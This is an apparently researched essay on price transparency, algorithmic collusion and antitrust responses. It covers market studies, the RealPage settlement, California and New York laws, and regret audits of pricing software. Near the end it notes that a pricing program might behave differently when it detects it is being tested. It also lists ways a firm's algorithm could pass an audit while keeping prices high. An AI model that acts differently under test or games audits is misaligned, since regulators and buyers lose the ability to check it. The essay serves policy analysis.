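Israeli supermarkets had to post the in-store price of every item online. *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising* (Ater and Rigbi, 2019) found that prices fell, mostly in premium chains. In the published version, Ater and Rigbi (2023) explain that cheaper chains began to cite the media's price comparisons in their advertisements, which made the advertised claims more credible. Chicago Booth's *How to drive down gas prices* reports a similar fall on Italian motorways, where signs showed drivers the fuel prices at nearby stations.

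| Market | What became public | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Danish concrete | Actual prices after discounts | Prices up 15–20% |
| Chilean petrol | Stations' current prices | Margins up 9% |
| German fuel | Stations' current prices | Petrol down 2.7%, diesel down 1.8%; later 1–2% |
| Israeli supermarkets | Prices of all items | Prices down 4–5% |
| Italian motorway fuel | Nearby stations' prices | Price down 1 cent a litre, about 20% of margins |

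A 2.7 per cent fall in the price of fuel is a much larger share of the station's margin, because most of the price is tax and wholesale cost. Effects on prices therefore cannot be compared directly with effects on margins.

### Sharing prices with rivals but not with drivers

If publishing prices can help both sellers and buyers, a platform that only sellers can use should favour collusion. In Melbourne, a private service called Informed Sources let the major petrol retailers see each other's prices in near real time, while drivers had no access. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports the economist David Byrne's finding that margins rose about 30 per cent between 2007 and 2013.

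The retailers did this without speaking to each other. Members of a petrol cartel in Quebec, by contrast, made up to 65 phone calls in a day to arrange a price increase. But the Melbourne retailers took about five years to settle on a new pattern and fought repeated price wars along the way. In one, the dominant retailer charged less than wholesale cost for four weeks. The retailers could monitor each other well, but they still had to work out which arrangement to choose. Stations in Perth had to announce the next day's prices to the authorities, and Luco cites research showing that they took twelve years to learn to coordinate through this system. Byrne and de Roos's *Learning to Coordinate* likewise describes a gradual shift to coordinated prices in an urban petrol market.

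Australia's competition regulator sued Informed Sources and the retailers, and one retailer, Coles, left the platform under a December 2015 settlement. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that competition then weakened. In a 2023 draft, Byrne and colleagues estimated that margins rose by 5.9 cents a litre at Coles and by 3.4 cents at its rivals, or about 50 per cent.

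They attribute this to commitment. A retailer that can no longer see its rivals' prices changes its own less often, so its rivals can raise theirs without fearing that it will quickly undercut them. In the example market, the seller that held its price at 5.64 against a learning program benefited in a similar way, but its profit rose by only 0.4 per cent, and its rival's by 3.6 per cent. In Melbourne, Coles's daily profit rose by 4 per cent and its rivals' profits by 38 to 77 per cent.

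The Melbourne result contradicts the rule that less monitoring means lower prices, but it does not show what happens when monitoring becomes harder for everyone. Informed Sources began to collect Coles's prices by hand, so the remaining retailers could still see every price. A related paper, *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2024), argues that removing only one firm from such a platform may not stop coordination. Three of the researchers had a professional connection to the case, because two had worked for the regulator and one for the retailer 7-Eleven.

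### Missing data or missing computing power?

Maymin predicts that transparency raises prices and that complexity protects competition. The Danish and Chilean results fit the prediction about transparency, but they also fit Stigler's 1964 argument, which needs no assumption about P and NP. Publishing prices gave sellers facts they lacked or could only gather slowly, rather than helping them solve a hard problem with data they already had.

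Transparency can also lower prices, as it did in Germany, Israel and Italy, because buyers use the information too. Prices seem to rise when disclosure mainly helps sellers watch each other, and to fall when it mainly helps buyers compare prices. Within Chile, the same website raised margins least where drivers searched most, which supports this explanation. But the evidence comes from only a few markets, and researchers proposed much of the explanation after seeing the results.

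None of these studies tests whether complexity protects competition. A test would have to compare markets where sellers have equally good data but demand depends on different numbers of hidden conditions. Israeli supermarkets sell many products, and making their prices public did not lead to higher prices. Maymin would expect this in a complex market, but shoppers' behavior and advertising by cheaper chains explain it at least as well.

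The German software study comes closest to Maymin's prediction about AI. Margins rose only when every station in a small market adopted the software, much as collusion in Maymin's model depends on the firm with the least computing capacity. But the stations' prices were already public, so no station needed the software to find out whether a rival had cut its price.

### List prices and secret discounts

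Petrol stations charge everyone the price on the sign, but many suppliers negotiate with each customer. Their rivals see the list price but not the discount, which is the kind of secret price cut Stigler wrote about. Even so, some sellers have coordinated only on list prices and left each other free to give any discount.

*Coordination on List Prices and Collusion in Negotiated Prices* (Harrington and Ye, 2017) shows how an agreement on list prices can raise the prices that customers pay. In their model, when sellers compete, those with low costs post low list prices to attract buyers, and those with high costs post high ones. Buyers therefore bargain less hard with a seller whose list price is high. If the sellers agree to post high list prices whatever their costs, buyers mistake them all for high-cost sellers and bargain less hard.

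Suppose a buyer values a product at 8 and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. A low-cost seller's unit cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 6, and a high-cost seller's anywhere between 4 and 8. The buyer's best offer is 5 if it believes the seller has low costs and 6 if it believes the seller has high costs. If sellers agree to post high list prices, a low-cost seller can pass as a high-cost one, which raises its expected profit per buyer from 1.125 to 2. The sellers don't have to monitor discounts, because the agreement covers only the public list prices, which nobody pays. The agreement works only if buyers think collusion is unlikely, since otherwise they would not take a high list price as a sign of high costs.

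American courts have disagreed about such schemes. In 1992 an appeals court called list prices for insulation "an awkward facilitator of price collusion" because customers received individual discounts. In 2014 another appeals court accepted that price lists for urethane chemicals had probably raised the starting point for negotiations. Similar list prices may not be enough to raise actual prices. In the Danish concrete market, the two largest producers had almost identical list prices in each region, but actual prices rose sharply only after the discounts became public.

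In Chile, egg producers published their list prices in a newspaper every Monday until October 2018, when the competition authority had them stop. Cussen and Montero (2024), in *Using List Prices to Collude or to Compete?*, found that list prices then fell by 15 per cent, and the prices that supermarkets and other large buyers negotiated fell by 4 per cent. Small shops mostly paid the list price, so the producers may have been colluding on it. But a producer acting alone could also benefit from publishing a high price for small shops, because supermarkets gain when their smaller competitors pay more, and the producer can bargain for part of that gain. The fall in prices is therefore good evidence that publication kept prices up, but it is not good evidence that producers kept them up for fear of retaliation.

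### Personalised prices

Software that offers each customer a different price could bring secret price cuts to shops that used to post one price for everyone. Rivals could still look for these cuts by posing as customers. If a seller gives a secret discount to one customer in ten, a rival that makes 30 test purchases has a 96 per cent chance of finding it. If only one customer in a hundred gets the discount, the rival needs about 300 purchases for a similar chance. Test purchases fail if the software recognises that the shopper is not a real customer.

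Even a discount that a rival discovers may be hard to interpret. If two sellers in the example market have settled on 7.5 for everyone, an offer of 6 is clearly a deviation. But if they usually charge less to customers who won't pay 7.5, an offer of 6 may be normal for that customer. A rival can tell only if it has similar data about the customer. Personalized pricing is therefore closer to Maymin's detection problem than posted pricing is, because hidden conditions determine whether a low price is a deviation.

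Rivals would still notice from their own sales that they had lost some customers, so personalised prices should delay the detection of price cuts more often than they prevent it. Sellers may also avoid the problem by leaving each other's regular customers alone, much as the firms in Sugaya and Wolitzky's cartel model stay out of each other's home markets.

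## Should regulators make monitoring harder?

Hiding price cuts from rivals can lower prices only where fear of retaliation keeps them high, and it may also hide prices from buyers. Proposals against algorithmic collusion therefore depend on its presumed cause. Maymin wants markets that are harder to monitor, American governments have focused on shared data and software, and Harrington and Hartline would regulate how pricing programs behave.

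### Making markets more complex

Maymin calls his policy "computational antitrust". Regulators would make price cuts hard to detect, much as cryptographers make codes hard to break. He suggests that they encourage product variety, add randomness to procurement and demand information, and require sellers to change prices at different times and use independently developed algorithms.

Regulators would use an index to judge whether a market is complex enough. Maymin defines this index as the size of the smallest detection problem that no polynomial-time algorithm solves more than half the time. But a program could store all the answers for problems of any fixed size, so the index cannot measure the complexity of an actual market.

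Variety and opacity can also raise prices, because buyers discipline sellers by comparing them. In the example market, each seller's average sales are

7 − 0.5 × own price − 0.5 × (own price − rival's price).

The last term represents customers who switch to the cheaper seller. If opacity or more distinctive products halve this switching, the Nash price rises from 5.33 to 6.2, while the joint-profit price stays at 7.5. If nobody switched, each seller would charge 7.5 without colluding. Even if halving the switching made collusion impossible, the average price would fall only if sellers would otherwise have charged the joint-profit price more than 40 per cent of the time. Buyers may value the variety that more distinctive products bring, but opacity gives them no such benefit.

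Staggered pricing would delay retaliation, but probably not by enough to prevent collusion. Patient sellers can deter even a cut that goes unnoticed for years, so a delay of a month hardly matters. Less frequent price changes may even help sellers collude. In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model, frequent adjustment destroys collusion, and in Melbourne, margins rose after Coles began changing its petrol prices less often.

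The case for independently developed algorithms is better, because they would be less likely than identical programs to underestimate how many customers a price cut would win. Identical programs can make this mistake if they change their prices together when they experiment. This advantage doesn't depend on making price cuts harder to detect.

Publishing prices can help colluding sellers as well as buyers, but regulators can often avoid this problem by hiding information only from sellers. A government that buys through sealed bids sees every offer, so it can still compare prices if it keeps the losing bids secret. The drawback is a greater risk of corruption, which opening bids in public helps to prevent.

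### Why the law looks for an agreement

American firms that charge the same high price generally do not break the Sherman Act unless they have agreed to do so. Similar prices may only mean that the firms have similar costs or watch each other. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, also pointed out in 1988 that a court can hardly order a firm to set prices without considering how its competitors will react. Plaintiffs therefore usually need further evidence of an agreement.

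Maymin concludes that the law should regulate firms' capacity to collude instead of their intent. Recent American cases and laws are narrower and target the software and data that connect competitors.

### RealPage and confidential rents

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The federal government and several states sued the company in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that landlords unlawfully agreed to share confidential data through RealPage and to use software that aligned their prices. The data included signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. Rules called "guardrails" allegedly overrode the model in ways that tended to raise rents.

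Signed leases can show discounts that don't appear in advertised rents, so sharing lease data could make secret price cuts easier to detect. But the government's case doesn't depend on landlords punishing each other, because competitors who base their rents on the same model and on each other's data may charge more without any threat of punishment.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. Its main terms are:

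- When the software recommends a rent, it may use only public data and the landlord's own confidential data, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- The existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state. Future models trained on confidential data may not distinguish areas within the country at all.
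- Landlords must be free to reject recommendations, and any limits on price changes must treat increases and decreases alike.
- RealPage may not survey landlords for confidential data or host discussions of their pricing strategies.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can extend this by up to 18 months.

One exception covers landlords with less than two years of data. RealPage may fill the gap with data from another owner's property in a different metropolitan area, but it may not give the same data to competing owners in one area, because their programs could then align prices by working from the same demand curve.

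The 12-month delay alone would not always stop a cartel, since cartels have used reliable sales figures that arrived a year late to punish members who lied. The limits on geography and on sharing data with landlords make such monitoring much harder here. Landlords can still watch each other's public offers. In a July 2026 filing, the U.S. Department of Justice defined public data to include the asking prices and concessions that a landlord would tell any prospective renter. The restrictions therefore mainly protect discounts that landlords do not offer openly.

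RealPage's lawyer told National Mortgage Professional (*RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, 2025) that using confidential data had lowered rents, because actual rents are typically below advertised ones. This is possible. If a rival in the example market advertised 7.5 but really charged 5.33, a seller that believed the advertisement would charge 5.875, rather than the 5.33 it would charge if it knew the real price. But RealPage has an obvious interest in the claim, and even if it is true, sharing the data may also have weakened competition. The law firm Taft argues in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that landlords can carry on mostly as before.

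Other parts of the litigation continue. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) reports that a court refused to dismiss the case around the start of October. The landlord LivCor has agreed to pay $7 million and to stop using other landlords' non-public data to set rents.

### California's AB 325

California's Assembly Bill 325 applies to every industry and took effect on 1 January 2026. The Division of Petroleum Market Oversight's *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), a letter to fuel sellers, quotes its main provisions. The law defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method used by two or more people that draws on competitor data to influence prices or other commercial terms. It forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also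 forbids coercing someone else to adopt a price the algorithm recommends.

California lawmakers dropped a plan to ban algorithms that use non-public competitor data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025). The final law also covers public data, but Bloomberg Government's *California Expands Its Antitrust Law for Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) reports that it does not affect firms that use their own pricing software. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025) suggests that the law may not prohibit anything new, because a violation requires conspiracy or coercion. The law would not obviously apply to separately run programs that learn to charge high prices without communicating.

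AB 325's change to court procedure may matter more. According to Morgan Lewis, plaintiffs in federal court generally have to present facts that exclude the possibility of independent action. Under AB 325, a California plaintiff needs only facts that make a conspiracy plausible. The lower standard makes it easier to start a case and obtain evidence, but parallel pricing without an agreement remains lawful.

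### New York's rent law

New York's law covers only housing but restricts more. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in October 2025, and it took effect in December. Multifamily Dive (2026) describes New York as the first state to impose such a ban. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025) applies to software that collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, analyses them and recommends rents or other terms. It applies whether or not the data are confidential.

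Under the law, a landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations is making an unlawful agreement, so the state does not have to show that landlords communicated with each other or punished price cuts. But the law may also apply to software that helps a landlord compete.

On 29 September 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked this provision. The order blocks only part of the law. According to Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test for Personalized Pricing Laws* (2026), the judge treated software's price recommendations as commercial speech and found that the provision probably restricts this speech unconstitutionally. The judge called the decision a "close call". The state has asked her to reconsider, and Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that RealPage opposes this.

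### Testing how a program behaves

None of these rules deals directly with independent programs that learn to keep prices high. In 2018 Harrington proposed prohibiting pricing algorithms that reward rivals for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting prices, even if the algorithms' owners had agreed on nothing. To decide which features to ban, researchers would let programs compete in simulations and look for features that appear when prices are high but not when prices are competitive. They would then test whether banning those features restored competition.

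This partly answers Breyer's objection, because a court could order a firm to stop using a program that retaliates. But competition can look like retaliation, because a seller that maximizes only its current profit also lowers its price when a rival does. The suspicious part is the seller's high price before the cut, when undercutting would have been more profitable. A ban on retaliation would also not cover programs that charge high prices whatever their rivals do, as Frick's PPO programs did.

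Regulators and colluding firms have to detect different things. A colluding firm knows which price its rivals are supposed to charge and looks for a departure from it. A regulator who sees a price of 7.5 must work out whether it is collusive, often without knowing the sellers' costs. If both sellers had a unit cost of 4.25 instead of 1, 7.5 would be the competitive price. A more complex market could therefore make collusion harder for regulators to prove while firms could still easily check their rivals' posted prices.

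A regulator can have legal powers that a rival seller lacks. It can demand a seller's program and records, run the program in a simulated market, and force as many price cuts there as it likes.

João Gata argued in 2019 that undecidability limits what regulators can learn by inspecting algorithms. No general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it will ever collude, for much the same reason that none can decide whether every program will eventually stop. But a regulator doesn't need a procedure that works for all programs. It can give one program a set of price histories and record the prices the program charges, and for a Q-learning program with 225 rows, it can check every row.

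Larger programs are harder to test completely. If a program uses the last 100 prices of each of two sellers, with 15 possible prices, there are more than 10²³⁵ possible price histories. Tests can cover only some of these, so they can reveal retaliation but cannot rule it out. A program might also behave differently if it detected that it was being tested. Regulators could allow only programs simple enough to check, although sellers would lose some useful software.

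### Audits for regret

Hartline and colleagues' 2024 audit estimates swap regret from the seller's own records, without inspecting the program's code. The records contain the probability the program assigned to each price, the price it charged and the resulting sales. The auditor uses periods when the program tried other prices to estimate what those prices would have earned.

The original audit required every price to have some chance of being tried. Hartline and two colleagues relaxed this requirement in 2025 by calculating the highest regret compatible with the records. A seller therefore cannot pass just because it never tried a lower price and so has no evidence that a cut would have been profitable.

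An audit may need a lot of data. Suppose a seller in the example market charges 7.5 in 95 per cent of periods and tries 5.875 at random in the rest, while its rival stays at 7.5. With the error rates used earlier for detecting price cuts, an auditor would need about 3,200 periods to show that 5.875 earns more. That is almost nine years of daily prices, but less than five months of hourly ones. The rival can detect the cut in three periods if it has reliable sales figures for both firms.

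A firm could pass and still charge high prices in several ways:

- It can pretend to have higher costs. At 7.5, a seller with a unit cost of 1 has no regret if it claims a cost of 4.25. Hartline and colleagues suggest limiting the costs a seller may claim to a reasonable range. But if the regulator knows only that the cost is at most 2, both sellers can charge 6.
- It can respond optimally to a rival that manipulates the market. The learner facing a fixed price distribution passes although its rival fails, so regulators would have to audit every seller.
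- Its price experiments can move together with its rival's. Its own records may then suggest that a lower price would win few customers. This possibility is an inference from Light and Wang's model, and an auditor could guard against it by examining both sellers' prices.

The audit would also fail some sellers that are merely bad at setting prices, a cost that Hartline accepts.

### Replacing or retraining programs

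Regulators could instead try to break up pairs of programs that have learned to collude, by making firms replace or retrain them. The re-matching experiments suggest this would work only temporarily, because Calvano and colleagues' programs regained most of the lost profit in less than a tenth of their original training time.

If the original training took 400,000 periods, that means fewer than 40,000. At 20 price changes a day, this is at most about five and a half years, so replacing a program every year might keep prices down. At one change a minute, it is at most four weeks. These figures come from a single simulated market, so regulators can't use them to set a timetable for real ones.

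Replacement would probably do less against language models, which can charge high prices from the start without a shared history. Retraining could even bring high prices back quickly where sellers leave rivals out of their demand estimates, as in Baek and colleagues' simulation of Boston rents.
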